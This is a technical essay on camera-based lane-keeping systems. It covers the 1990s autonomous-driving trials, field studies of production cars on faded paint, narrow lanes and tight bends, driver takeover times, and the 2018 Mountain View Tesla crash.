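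So the system gave up control when darkness or an obstruction hid the paint, but the driver had to take over where the road had none. This may be because a dark or blocked view contains little that resembles a marking, so the loss is easy to detect, while an unpainted road in good light still has seams and edges that might pass GOLD's tests. But the driver could see the unpainted stretch coming and may have taken over before the program could react.

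The project warns that the other logged data, including the distance to the right-hand line, are incorrect in all four situations. A distance recorded where no line exists is consistent with a silent failure, but it doesn't prove that ARGO was steering by that number.

Four disengagements are too few to show how reliably GOLD noticed its own errors. But the most important lesson the Munich group drew from the VaMP trip was that the next system should assess the quality of its own results and detect errors at every level, from single image features to driving decisions.

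### What the percentages leave out

Navlab 5 has the highest automatic share at 98.2%, followed by VaMP at 95% and ARGO at 91% or 94%. This ranking means very little. VaMP's driver had to correct errors in speed control as well as steering. When a car cut in front of Navlab 5, the researcher at the brake responded, which did not lower RALPH's share. ARGO lost distance at toll stations and in queues, where nobody expected it to drive. The routes also differed in traffic, tunnels and road works.

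Trip length matters too. Humans steered Navlab 5 for 84 km, about as far as they drove VaMP, but Navlab 5's trip was nearly three times as long.

The automatic share would be 98.2% whether those 84 km were a single stretch of new asphalt, where a researcher calmly took the wheel in advance, or 840 emergencies of 100 metres each, one every 5.5 km. A researcher who grabbed the wheel just before a collision and let go 20 metres later would lower the share by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. If the system failed silently, the distance it covered before somebody noticed would even count as automatic driving.

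ARGO's stages show the same problem with real data. Dividing the automatic distance by the longest automatic stretch gives the minimum number of stretches, and the minimum number of interruptions is one less. The last column assumes that the percentages are shares of distance.

| Stage | Distance | Automatic share | Longest automatic stretch | Fewest possible interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
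| Parma to Turin | 245 km | 93.3% | 23.4 km | 9 |
| Turin to Pavia | 175 km | 85.1% | 42.2 km | 3 |
| Pavia to Ferrara | 340 km | 86.4% | 54.3 km | 5 |
| Ferrara to Ancona | 260 km | 91.1% | 15.1 km | 15 |
| Ancona to Rome | 365 km | 91.1% | 20.8 km | 15 |
| Rome to Florence | 280 km | 95.4% | 30.6 km | 8 |
| Florence to Parma | 195 km | 95.1% | 25.9 km | 7 |

ARGO drove a higher percentage of the stage to Ancona automatically than of the stage to Ferrara, but its longest run without a break on the Ancona stage was 15.1 km. Over the whole tour there were at least 62 interruptions, or one every 30 km on average. Some were for tolls and queues, so the total is not a count of lane-detection failures.

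Later trials used similar percentages. In 2015 the car-parts supplier Delphi sent an Audi with radar, cameras and laser sensors 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York, mostly on highways. Durbin (2015) reports that it drove itself 99% of the time and that drivers took over in very tricky situations, such as a construction zone. The 99% is a share of time, in which road works driven at half speed count twice as much as they would in a share of distance.

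### Motorways and other roads

The three trips of the 1990s covered about 8,000 km, and the computers steered for well over 90% of it. The Munich group had started with motorways because they are the most structured roads. Dickmanns points to their limited access, lack of level crossings, and strict rules for lane width, curvature and slope. The trials support relying on those regularities for most of a motorway journey, as long as a driver is watching. ARGO even stayed in automatic mode through the junction between the A4 and A13 motorways, at low speed.

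The trials don't show that the driver was unnecessary, because humans drove for roughly 330 km in total. The trials were also too short to reveal rare failures. If a dangerous error happens on average once every 100,000 km, the chance of seeing it at least once in 8,000 km is about 8%.

Other roads were largely untested in this way. Dickmanns reports that by 1992 VaMoRs had driven on state roads and minor unsealed roads at up to 50 km/h, and that VaMoRs and VaMP together covered about 10,000 km automatically on many types of road. But we can't tell from that total how often a human took over on each type. Dickmanns expected ordinary roads to be harder because they had oncoming traffic, crossings, narrower lanes and potholes near the shoulder, and he considered city traffic beyond the systems of the time.

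An error that is harmless on a motorway can also matter more on a country road. ARGO normally kept its right tyre 80 centimetres from the line, so a 30-centimetre shift towards the line would have left 50. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 2.8-metre country lane has 50 centimetres on each side, and the same shift would leave 20 on one side. Missing paint stopped ARGO twice in the published hour, but a system that needs paint could not drive an unmarked country road at all.

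## Measuring production lane keeping against paint, width and curvature

The long trials of the 1990s gave one percentage for a whole journey. An engineer who wants to judge whether a car can cope with 2.7-metre lanes or a bend of 300-metre radius needs to connect each failure to the stretch of road where it happened. Researchers have tested production cars this way since at least 2017.

### What to record

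A lane-keeping system can fail to detect a line, let the car run off centre, or disengage. A test should record all three failures, because any of them can occur without the others. A system that follows a tar seam may show a green light while the car drifts towards the verge, and only a separate measurement of the car's position would reveal the failure.

The testers should also measure the road without relying on the system they are testing. They can survey lane width and curve radius, and use a reflectometer to measure retroreflection, which is how much headlight a marking reflects back towards the driver. If they took the lane width from the car's camera, a misread line could cause both the failure and a wrong width, and they would wrongly blame narrow lanes.

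The analysis has to include uneventful passes as well as failures, and separate the effects of conditions that tend to occur together. Country roads are often narrow, worn and winding, so a fair test of width compares narrow and wide lanes with similar paint and curvature, or uses a regression to adjust for differences in paint and curvature.

The car has to be tested many times at each location. If it gets through a bend ten times without failing, its true failure rate there could still be about 26%, because a car with that failure rate has a 5% chance of ten clean passes. By the same 5% criterion, it takes about 300 clean passes to lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 1%. Both figures assume that the passes are independent, and ten runs on the same sunny morning aren't, because they share the same light and weather.

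### More than 60 models, mostly in Florida

*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of cars, with more than 60 models. It combines over 200 hours of driving in Florida, recorded from summer 2024 by drivers who used lane keeping whenever it was legal and safe, with over 80 hours of everyday driving from more than 80 volunteers in over 30 regions of the world.

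The recordings come from *OpenLKA*, which reports a larger total of 389 hours and 62 models. Nineteen models rented at Tampa airport account for 323 of those hours. Volunteers recorded the other 66 hours in 52 models, an average of 76 minutes per model, and those hours include driving without assistance. The data therefore cover the 19 rented models much more thoroughly than the rest. The Florida routes included two interstate motorways and a two-lane rural road, with some driving in heavy rain, at night and on worn markings.

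A device behind the windscreen filmed the road and read the car's internal messages, including those showing whether lane keeping was active. It also ran openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, which estimated the distance to each line and the curvature of the road but did not control the car. A vision-language model labelled the paint, weather and lighting. In a check of 2,000 images, its labels matched human labels on over 94% of the items. Where they differed, the model tended to rate conditions as worse than people did.

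Wang and colleagues treat a deviation of more than 0.25 metres from the lane's centre as an anomaly. A deviation of more than 0.65 metres, or any disengagement, is a critical failure. In a lane 3.35 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide that is 0.65 metres off centre has less than 8 centimetres left on one side. A disengagement on an empty, straight road counts as equally critical, and the definition doesn't distinguish between the system disengaging itself and the driver switching it off.

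The position measurement is the weak point. Openpilot also uses a camera to find the paint, so worn lines can cause errors in its measurements at the same places where they cause errors in the car's own system. The dataset's developers point out that the distances to the two lines add up to a steady road width, and that changes in the estimated position match the car's sideways speed. Both checks are useful, but neither would reveal a constant error. If openpilot placed both lines 20 centimetres too far left, the measured width would still be right.

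### Faded lines, pale concrete and sharp bends

On nearly straight roads with clear lines, the cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre. Wang and colleagues found three dominant conditions among the failures: faded markings, low contrast between the markings and the pavement, and sharp bends. Faded markings were especially troublesome when combined with poor light, bad weather or complicated road geometry. When several conditions coincided, cars often strayed by more than 0.8 metres.

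One car on a pale road with white lines drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left while a large truck was passing on the left, and the driver took over. This failure is to be expected from any method that compares paint with the surface beside it, as GOLD's pattern test did, because even fresh white paint doesn't stand out much against concrete that is almost as bright.

The results do not include a failure rate per kilometre. Wang and colleagues compared all the failures with a similar amount of randomly selected normal driving. This design can show which conditions make failure more likely, but it fixes the proportion of failures in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lines are faded in 40% of the failures and 10% of the normal samples. The odds of failure are then six times as high on faded lines as on others, whether the cars fail once every kilometre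 or once every thousand.

Wang and colleagues also trained two machine-learning models to predict normal operation, deviation or disengagement from the road and weather. Curvature and lane markings mattered most. The risk of deviation rose markedly above a curvature of 0.006 per metre (a radius below about 167 metres), and reliability declined above 60.7 mph (98 km/h). I would treat that speed as approximate in road design, because the sample pools too many vehicle models to support a figure precise to 0.1 mph.

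### How a bend can exceed the steering

A car can also leave its lane with both lines in full view. Wang and colleagues show a Hyundai Ioniq 5 on a sharp left-hand bend that ended up 1.2 metres to the right of the lane's centre, because its steering built up too slowly for the tightening curve. They explain such cases with a short model. To follow a bend, a car needs a sideways acceleration from its tyres of:

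a = v²/R − gβ

Here v is the speed in metres per second, R is the bend's radius, g is 9.8 m/s² and β is the bank in radians. The model assumes that the steering torque T is proportional to a, with a constant K. At a steady speed and on a constant bank, only the curvature 1/R changes along the road, so the torque has to change by Kv² times the change in curvature per metre. The car covers v metres every second, which gives:

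dT/dt = Kv³ × (change in 1/R per metre)

A bend can therefore be too tight for the system's maximum steering, or tighten too quickly for the rate at which the system may turn the wheel. On an unbanked road that goes from straight to a radius of 250 metres over 60 metres, the sideways acceleration has to reach 1.6 m/s² in 3 seconds at 72 km/h, and 2.5 m/s² in 2.4 seconds at 90 km/h. The 25% increase in speed almost doubles the rate at which sideways acceleration must build up.

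Wang and colleagues therefore recommend larger radii, longer transitions into bends, and lower speed limits where the road has neither. The formula doesn't include torque limits for particular cars, so a road authority can use it to compare two bends but not to calculate a speed limit.

Their measurements of ordinary cornering are harder to interpret. They fitted a straight line to the cars' positions near the middle of bends:

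deviation in metres = 0.214 − 8.327 × curvature

They conclude that cars drift outwards as bends get sharper, whereas skilled human drivers move slightly inwards. But if curvature is measured in 1/metre, a bend of 200-metre radius adds only 4 centimetres of drift, a fifth of the constant term. The typical drift in a bend therefore seems small, and the 1.2-metre error was an exceptional failure that the linear fit doesn't predict.

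### The highest speed one BMW could hold

García, Camacho-Torregrosa and Padovani Baez (2020), in *Examining the effect of road horizontal alignment on the speed*, measured how fast a 2017 BMW 520d could take a bend before its lane-keeping light turned from green to orange. Between May and July 2017 they drove it through 178 bends around Valencia in Spain, counting each direction separately. They changed the speed in steps of 10 km/h, then in smaller ones, until they knew the limit to within 2 km/h, which took more than ten passes per bend on average.

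After removing cases with another clear cause, such as a sharp crest or a slip road, they had 132 usable speeds. For radii up to about 900 metres, the best fit was:

highest speed in km/h = 16.36 + 0.2299R − 0.0001274R²

The formula accounts for 84% of the variation in speed. For wider bends, the estimate stays at 120 km/h because the team couldn't test far above the speed limit.

For a bend of 300-metre radius, the formula gives 74 km/h, or 20.5 metres per second. The sideways acceleration is 20.5²/300, or 1.4 m/s². At 90 km/h, which is 25 metres per second, the same bend needs 25²/300, or 2.1 m/s², half as much again as the system managed. A 3% bank would take about 0.3 m/s² off both figures. The same calculation for other radii gives:

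| Radius | Highest speed, from the formula | v²/R |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 57 km/h | 1.3 m/s² |
| 300 m | 74 km/h | 1.4 m/s² |
| 500 m | 99 km/h | 1.5 m/s² |
| 800 m | 119 km/h | 1.4 m/s² |

The speed doubles across the table while the acceleration hardly changes, which is what a limit on steering would produce. Poor lane detection is a less likely explanation, because the car followed the same markings at lower speeds. But a steering limit doesn't explain why the system did not work at all on bends with a radius under 170 metres, even below 50 km/h, where v²/R is only about 1.1 m/s². The camera may have lost the lines there, or BMW may have programmed a cut-off.

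On bends with a radius under 450 metres, the highest speed at which the system could keep the car in its lane was below the speed that 85% of drivers stay under. On a 5.5 km stretch of rural road, driven at the 90 km/h limit, lane keeping was unavailable 35% of the time. García and colleagues argue that a road with only a few such bends may be more dangerous than one with many, because drivers soon stop relying on the system on a winding road.

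### Two newer cars on winding roads

The Valencia group has since tested two newer Level 2 cars, a 2018 Audi Q2 and a 2022 Volkswagen Tiguan, in *A Bayesian approach to planning support on two-lane rural roads* (López, Moll and colleagues, May 2026). One driver took both cars along three rural roads with a total length of 159 km, in July 2023 and February 2024. The team divided the roads into 33 segments of similar character and recorded the share of each segment over which the system stayed engaged. Two cars and two directions gave 132 observations, of which 130 were usable.

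They measure how winding a segment is by adding up all its changes of direction and dividing by its length. The unit is the gon, a hundredth of a right angle, so a road at 100 gon/km turns through 90 degrees every kilometre, and one at 400 gon/km turns through a full circle. The model predicts that the systems stay engaged for more than 90% of the distance below 100 gon/km and less than half above 250 gon/km. Above 400 gon/km, the median prediction is under 25%, with a 95% credible interval of 13% to 37%.

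The two cars did not differ significantly. Average radius, length of the straights and the sharpness of crests and dips had no clear effect once the model included how winding the road was. Hills may still cause problems, since López and colleagues cite an earlier field test in which a Level 2 car struggled on crests where the slope changed by 1% within 30 metres or less.

The markings were generally good, and the team excluded disengagements they suspected were caused by bad paint. This helps isolate the effect of geometry, but a driver on the same roads would also experience the excluded failures. The interval may also be too narrow, because the model appears to treat the four observations from each segment as if they came from separate roads.

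The result is harder to interpret because the systems needed a speed of at least 65 km/h to stay engaged. On the most winding segment, the average radius was about 100 metres. Taking a bend that tight at 65 km/h requires a lateral acceleration of 3.3 m/s², more than twice what the BMW could manage. A car that slows for the bend drops below the minimum speed, while one that keeps its speed may need more steering than the system can provide. Some of the lost engagement may therefore come from the minimum speed rather than from difficulty in following the road.

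### Losing sight of the line

Cafiso and Pappalardo (2020), in *Rendimiento de los sistemas para mantenerse en el carril (LSS)*, tested the camera without the steering to find out how often it fails on bends. They fitted a Mobileye 6, an add-on camera that detects lane markings, to a University of Catania road-survey vehicle that measured the road's geometry with its own instruments. They drove on rural two-lane roads in Italy, in daylight and on dry pavement with visible markings, and collected 76 km of data in 1,934 sections averaging 39 metres.

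The camera failed to detect the marking in 2.1% of the sections. Where the radius was under 200 metres, it failed in 27 of 346 sections, or 7.8% (95% interval 5.4% to 11.1%). Elsewhere it failed in 14 of 1,588, or 0.9% (0.5% to 1.5%). If sections were of similar length in both groups, the camera failed roughly once every 500 metres in the tight bends and once every 4.5 km on the rest. The vehicle covered some roads several times, so the sections aren't fully independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

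Speed made no visible difference on bends with a radius between 70 and 200 metres, where the camera failed in 6.4% of sections below 51 km/h and 6.2% above. This fits the idea that tight bends can hide a line from the camera at any speed, while the steering limit depends strongly on speed. The distinction may be less clear in practice, since *Experimental analysis of road characteristics impact on the performance*, a later study of rural two-lane roads, reports that both curvature and driving speed affected the probability of a fault.

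A Dutch test more clearly separates problems detecting the lane from problems steering through bends. *Infrastructure Assessment for Operational Design Domain of Lane-Keeping System* (Chaudhary, 2021), a master's thesis, tested two production cars, X and Y, on a route of about 200 km, mainly on provincial roads. Cameras filmed the dashboards and the road, and a contractor measured the markings' retroreflection. Car X failed to detect the lane only twice, but it steered through only 38 of the route's 90 bends without human help. Car Y steered through 19. Neither car could steer through bends made up of several arcs of different radius.

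The car with almost perfect lane detection still needed help on more than half of the bends. Better paint would have made little difference there, and a map of disengagements alone wouldn't show that.

### When the lane is too narrow

Lane width had an unusually sharp effect on the same BMW model's automatic steering. For *Influence of Lane Width on Semi-Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, García and Camacho-Torregrosa (2020) drove the car along 81 straight lanes of a ring road in Valencia, each 2.28 to 3.80 metres wide. They drove each lane at least ten times, by day and at about 50 km/h. Automatic steering never worked in lanes narrower than 2.50 metres and always worked in lanes wider than 2.75 metres. At 2.72 metres, it had a 50% chance of working.

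Ten passes per lane leave a lot of uncertainty about any one lane. Lane keeping worked on six of the ten passes in a lane 2.60 metres wide, but failed on every pass in several lanes just under 2.75 metres. García and Camacho-Torregrosa suspect that something else about those lanes, such as the pattern of the markings, added to the effect of width.

They also don't show why narrow lanes caused trouble. The vision software may have rejected them, in which case a truck with the same system would have the same limit. Or the system may have needed room to steer. At 2.75 metres, the BMW had 0.44 metres free on each side, not counting its mirrors. A heavy vehicle that needed as much would require lanes of 3.43 to 3.48 metres. Testing the same system in a narrower car would help settle this, because the limit would drop below 2.75 metres only if it came from steering.

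In the Dutch test, car Y detected the lane in only 57% of sections. Where lanes were under 3 metres wide, it missed them along most of the route. Surprisingly, detection was worse on the most reflective markings than on duller ones. Chaudhary found that many of the most reflective markings were on narrow lanes, or on lanes with a solid line on the left and a dashed one on the right, which car Y also handled badly. In 17.2 km of night driving without either condition, it missed the lane once.

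Chaudhary suggests the manufacturer may have deliberately disabled the function in narrow lanes. In Japan, where car Y's maker has its head office, expressways have lanes wider than 3 metres and many other roads have narrower ones, so a width limit would keep the system on the roads it was meant for. If so, the camera detected the lines but the software rejected the lane, which would look the same to the driver as a failure to detect the lines.

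The 3-metre figure is less certain than it sounds because Chaudhary's cameras had calibration faults and measured different widths for the same route on different days. The analysis includes lanes recorded as more than 4 metres wide, although manual measurements along the route ranged from 2.73 to 3.42 metres. The broad contrast between the cars doesn't depend on the camera measurements, since X detected nearly every lane on the roads where Y missed many.

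In an earlier Dutch test, reported in *Road Infrastructure Requirements for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems*, Reddy, Farah and colleagues (2020) drove two cars over routes of about 600 km, one with lane keeping and one with only a lane-departure warning. In lanes under 2.5 metres wide and on left-hand bends, the lane-keeping car drove significantly to the left of the centre, which in the Netherlands is towards oncoming traffic on a two-way road. They also recommend that road authorities remove distracting "lines", including asphalt repair patches, which supports the suspicion that lane-keeping systems can mistake a repair strip for paint.

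### Limits that belong to one car and one software version

No common threshold emerges from these tests:

| Test | Vehicle or camera | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| García and colleagues | 2017 BMW 520d | Radius of 170 m; about 74 km/h at 300 m |
| García and Camacho-Torregrosa | 2017 BMW 520d | Lane width of 2.50 to 2.75 m |
| Cafiso and Pappalardo | Mobileye 6 add-on camera | More faults below a radius of 200 m |
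| Chaudhary | Car Y | Lane width of about 3 m |
| Chaudhary | Car X | No width limit found for detection |
| López and colleagues | 2018 Audi Q2, 2022 Volkswagen Tiguan | Under half engaged above 250 gon/km |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 60 models | More deviations below a radius of about 167 m |

A 2.9-metre lane was wide enough for the BMW and car X, but mostly not for car Y. The Dutch authorities might have widened roads that X could already use if they had tested only Y, or told every driver that the roads were ready if they had tested only X.

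The tests published in 2020 and 2021 are now useful mainly for their methods and as evidence about older cars still on the road. López and colleagues published in 2026, but the newer of their two cars dates from 2022. Even the recordings that Wang and colleagues used mix many models and software versions. Wang and colleagues mention that Tesla's Full Self-Driving system could already adjust its position in bends and move away from large vehicles, while most cars they observed kept rigidly to the centre of the lane.

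A software update can change what a car detects, how hard it can steer and where its lane keeping will operate, without any visible change to the car. A threshold is therefore useful only when reported with the car model, software version and test date, and an update to the camera or steering software is a reason to test again. A road authority can't assume that designing for one car's limit will cover the others, but it can keep a list of places where several cars fail.

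### What drivers do before the system fails

Drivers also affect the data, because they can switch assistance off before a difficult bend. Hu, Cicchino and colleagues (2022), in *Use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation on horizontal curves*, studied everyday driving on American motorways in two 2016 Range Rover Evoques and two 2017 Volvo S90s. They compared bends with a radius under about 700 metres to straight roads and bends with a radius of at least 1,160 metres. After accounting for traffic, Volvo drivers were 75% less likely to have Pilot Assist, which steers as well as controlling speed, switched on in the sharper bends.

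Use of adaptive cruise control, which only controls speed, also fell, by 66% in the Volvos and 72% in the Range Rovers. Most of the decline may therefore reflect how drivers feel about any automation in a bend, or where sharp motorway bends tend to be, such as at interchanges, rather than a problem with the steering.

Data from ordinary drivers can make a system look better than it is. If drivers switch it off before the bends where it would have failed, those bends produce few recorded failures. A test driver who keeps it on for as long as is safe, as the Florida drivers did, comes closer to finding its real limit.

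## Noticing that an assumption has failed, and returning control

A false assumption causes a crash in several steps. The program reports a wrong lane, the controller steers towards it, a warning comes late or not at all, and the driver doesn't correct the car in time. On uneven motorways, ARGO shifted sideways but got no further than the second step, and the lanes were wide enough that this did no harm.

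Drivers can also compensate for a system's error without reporting any difference. Romano, Maggi and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of lane keeping assist system camera misalignment on driver behavior*, studied slightly misaligned cameras, which can result from a windscreen replacement. They cite tests by an American insurers' institute in which misalignments of 0.4 to 0.6 degrees caused position errors of up to 27 inches (0.69 metres). In their simulator, 16 people drove with lane keeping that aimed up to 0.66 metres to one side. The largest error moved the average driver 0.1 metres in the same direction, and some drivers 0.2 metres. The drivers made more steering corrections, but their ratings of workload and comfort didn't change significantly.

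The simulated system only nudged the wheel, so the drivers could easily resist it. A system that steers continuously would probably pass on more of the error. The measured effect is also rather uncertain, because average lane position differed by 0.12 to 0.15 metres between the first and last drives, even though neither had any camera error.

*Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) examines production lane keeping that doesn't warn the driver. In 22% of its "silent" seconds, or 48 seconds per hour of driving, the driver was not in control and the system's status gave no warning. Over the next three seconds, the car's lateral position varied much more than it did after the comparison seconds, in which the driver was also not in control.

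The 48-second figure is approximate because the study infers who is steering from the torque on the wheel. In Toyota's logs, a quarter of the readings taken while the system was steering were above 79 units, and a quarter of those taken while it wasn't were below 85. Any cut-off between those values therefore misclassifies about a quarter of each group.

### How long the driver has

At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres a second. If a wrong lane estimate turns it 1 degree away from the lane's direction, it moves sideways at 27.8 × sin 1°, or about 0.48 m/s. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side and reaches the line in about 1.75 seconds. A narrower lane or a larger heading error leaves less time:

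| Heading error at 100 km/h | Sideways speed | Time to the line, 3.6 m lane | Time to the line, 2.8 m lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.24 m/s | 3.5 s | 1.9 s |
| 1° | 0.48 m/s | 1.75 s | 0.9 s |
| 2° | 0.97 m/s | 0.9 s | 0.5 s |

The driver has to act a little earlier than this, because the car keeps drifting while the correction takes effect. If the driver corrects with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², a car with a 1-degree error moves another 0.12 metres towards the line. In the 3.6-metre lane, the correction therefore has to start within 1.5 seconds.

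Drivers usually take longer than that, even after a warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* gives an average of about 2.72 seconds between a takeover request and the driver's first action. By then, the car in the example would be nearly half a metre over the line. For an average driver to correct it in time, the request would have to come 1.2 seconds, or 34 metres, before the car began to drift. The program would therefore have to recognise the problem in its view of the road ahead, before the drift starts.

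The same study tested two real cars in situations beyond their systems' abilities. On average, car A requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and car B 0.47 seconds before. If the cars kept drifting at the same rate, a driver who needed 2.72 seconds to respond would act when car A was 0.8 metres over the line, or car B 1.7 metres over.

A silent failure is worse because the driver gets no request to take over. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which excludes the time a driver needs to notice an unannounced error. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people drove a simulator whose Level 2 steering reached its limit in a bend, and all of them entered the oncoming lane. Their steering reactions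 took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, partly because they first had to put their hands on the wheel. If a driver noticed the 1-degree drift once the car had moved 0.3 metres sideways, which takes 0.6 seconds, even the fastest of those reactions would come just after the car reached the line.

*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites evidence that drivers busy with another task respond more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures and leave the lane more often. It also cites evidence that projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen improved takeovers. A driver who sees that path bend towards an exit could correct the car before it turns, but only if they are looking at the road.

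### High confidence in the wrong line

A program could warn the driver earlier if its uncertainty rose whenever its lane estimate was wrong. A Kalman filter doesn't necessarily work like that. When it combines a prediction of variance P with a measurement of variance R, the variance of the new estimate is:

new variance = PR/(P + R)

The measured position doesn't appear in this formula, so the filter's uncertainty falls by the same amount whether the measurement came from paint or from a tar seam.

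In the earlier example, the predicted offset has a standard deviation of 0.10 metres and each measurement has one of 0.20 metres. If the prediction is correct but the next ten measurements all come from a seam 0.30 metres to one side of the paint, the estimate moves 0.21 metres towards the seam while its standard deviation falls to 0.05 metres. This calculation ignores the uncertainty that a real filter adds between images. The true position is then four standard deviations from the estimate, and the probability of an error that large, calculated from the filter's own standard deviation, is less than one in 10,000.

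Many filters reject measurements that are too far from the prediction, but a limit of three standard deviations here would be 0.67 metres, so the filter would accept the seam. A line that diverges slowly is even harder to reject. An exit line that moves 1 metre sideways over 100 metres of road shifts by only about a centimetre between images at 100 km/h.

The other assumptions can seem to confirm a wrong detection. If a program detects one line and places the second at an assumed width, the two are parallel by construction, so checking whether they are parallel cannot expose an error. *Second Annual Report for Perception for Outdoor Navigation* (Thorpe and Kanade, 1991) describes a guard-rail tracker that assigned high confidence to any line that fitted the data well and lay roughly where the program expected it. A seam beside a fading line can meet both conditions. Kluge's chapter in the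 same report warns of masking, in which several false points shift the fitted curve so far that none of them looks unusual.

Misleading paint can also divert lane keeping, even when the detector correctly identifies it as paint. Fortune (2017) describes a video of a Tesla crashing at road works where workers had shifted the lanes. They had barely covered the old stripe, and the reflective markers that replaced it were much less obvious. Fortune judged from the video that misleading markings had probably caused the crash, but this was not an official finding.

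### Checks that can expose a wrong lane

A useful check needs evidence that doesn't depend on the assumption in question. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* makes a related point, that a vehicle can lose the ability to drive safely and to monitor its own performance at the same time. The main checks have different weaknesses:

| Check | Sign of trouble | Main weakness |
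|---|---|---|
| Lane shape | Lines diverge or the width jumps | Real exits and pitch look similar |
| Model fit | Many points lie far from the curve | False points may agree with one another |
| Expected features | A predicted line is missing | Worn paint and trucks also remove lines |
| Map | The camera and map show different layouts | The map may be old or the car's position wrong |
| Another sensor | Its road edge or free space contradicts the lane | Both sensors may fail in the same conditions |
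| Other vehicles' paths | Traffic doesn't follow the estimated lane | Roads may be empty, and drivers change lanes |
| Sensor-failure model | Reports conflict with earlier ones | A consistent error can look reliable |

YARF was an early program that treated missing features as information. When a tracker failed to find a line that the road model predicted, YARF recorded the failure and grouped it with others from several images. Finding a consistent gap in a double yellow centre line was a first step towards detecting an intersection. Kluge and Thorpe report experiments in which YARF detected intersections and changes in lane structure this way.

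Grouping the failures matters because one missing line is weak evidence that the road layout has changed. When a truck hides the paint, the gap in the markings usually moves along the road with it, while the gap at an intersection stays in place as the car approaches. A program that detects the new layout can stop extending the old lane and load a new model. Kluge assumed that someone would normally prepare those models in advance, so YARF could detect an unfamiliar layout but have no suitable model for it.

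YARF produced a brief warning of this kind at the motorway exit where it went wrong. Its trackers for the left-hand line reported failure one image before the program settled on the exit lane. A check that waited for several more images would have missed the best evidence.

ALVINN did not track lines, so its failures could not be detected from missing lines. Thorpe and Kanade write that such a network will "cheerfully suggest a steering direction, even if incorrect". The group used the network's output to reconstruct the image it should have received, then compared that with the real one. If the reconstruction showed a single-lane road and the camera showed several lanes, the large mismatch was a reason to ignore that network. The check used the whole image, including parts that a line tracker would not have searched, but the group still had to decide how much weight to give each pixel.

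Other vehicles can provide evidence about the road farther ahead. *Spatial Road Representation for Driving in Complex Scenes* describes a system that combines direct detection of the road with a layout inferred from how traffic behaves. This substantially increased the range at which the system could detect the road and made its planned paths smoother. If five cars continue straight where the program reports a bend, the program should at least lower its confidence in the bend.

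A program can also allow for temporary failures of its line detector. *An ego-lane estimation method with sensor failure modelling*, by Ballardini, Cattaneo and colleagues, does this with a hidden Markov model that estimates which lane of a motorway the car is in. Such a model uses a series of imperfect measurements to estimate something that can't be observed directly.

A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose the program assigns a 98% probability to the car being in the middle of three lanes and 1% to each of the others. There is a 5% chance that the detector has failed, in which case it reports a lane at random. A working detector is right 95% of the time, and its errors are split equally between the other two lanes. If the detector reports the right-hand lane, the program still gives the middle lane a probability of 80%, and the probability that the detector has failed rises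 from 5% to 34%.

Ballardini and colleagues achieved 86.71% accuracy over more than 50 km, almost 10% better than their earlier work. The remaining error rate of about 13% is too high for the result alone to decide whether a car may keep steering. The method also gives no offset within the lane, so it can't detect a gradual drift. They point out that combining satellite positioning with ordinary maps usually doesn't identify the lane. Such a map could still show that an exit is coming up on the left, which is a good reason to distrust a line that veers left there.

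### The cost of false alarms

Making any of these checks more sensitive also produces more false alarms. If a check wrongly fails one image in 10,000, a camera taking 25 images a second produces nine false alarms an hour. Waiting for five failures in a row removes nearly all of them if the errors are independent, but often they aren't, since one shadow can spoil many images in succession. The wait also takes 0.2 seconds, during which the car with the 1-degree error drifts another 0.1 metres.

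Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous errors are rare. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 km, and its check catches all of them but also gives a false alarm every 100 km. Ten of every eleven alarms are then false.

Romano and colleagues cite research showing that drivers often disable lane-departure warnings, presumably because of nuisance and false alarms. They also cite a study in which drivers who received late or missing warnings performed much like drivers with no warning system. A designer who delays the warning to be more certain may therefore lose most of its benefit.

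An unnecessary disengagement is also risky. In another cited experiment, drivers' lane position varied more after automatic steering stopped. Braking automatically on weak evidence can also be harmful. In the second part of the 32-driver simulator study, 25 drivers couldn't override a false emergency brake with the accelerator. It seems better to match the response to the strength of the evidence. For instance, the program could show an early visual alert when one line disappears, then play a sound and slow the car gradually if it can't confirm the lane.

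### Mountain View, 23 March 2018

A fatal crash in Mountain View, California, shows how a lane error can combine with other failures. A 2017 Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 with Autopilot controlling its speed and steering. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its investigation, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the car was in the second lane from the left, which continued along the highway. The lane to its left was an exit. A paved wedge with painted edges, called a gore, separated the two lanes and ended at a concrete barrier.

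Wagman (2020), in *Tesla crash*, reports the sequence that the NTSB obtained from the car's data:

| Time before impact | Distance to the barrier's crash cushion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 s | | The car follows another vehicle about 25 m ahead, with cruise control set to 121 km/h |
| 5.9 s | 171 m | Autopilot steers left and detects no steering by the driver from here to impact |
| About 5 s | | Autopilot loses the lane lines and begins to follow lines to the left |
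| 3.9 s | 114 m | It no longer detects the vehicle ahead and accelerates from 100 km/h |
| About 3.5 s | | It reports a high-confidence line on the right, with the car nearly centred in the gore |
| 0 s | 0 m | The car hits the cushion at 114 km/h |

The driver, Walter Huang, didn't brake or steer. The collision warning gave no alert, and automatic emergency braking didn't activate. Huang died of his injuries.

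Autopilot began to steer left almost a second before it lost the lane lines, so losing them can't fully explain the turn. NTSB staff could not determine exactly why the car turned, but they thought the likely reason was a combination of faded lines, bright sunshine and the vehicle ahead. The Washington Post's *In 2018 crash, Tesla’s Autopilot just followed the lane lines* (2024) quotes Tesla's lawyers describing one lane line as "faded and nearly obliterated".

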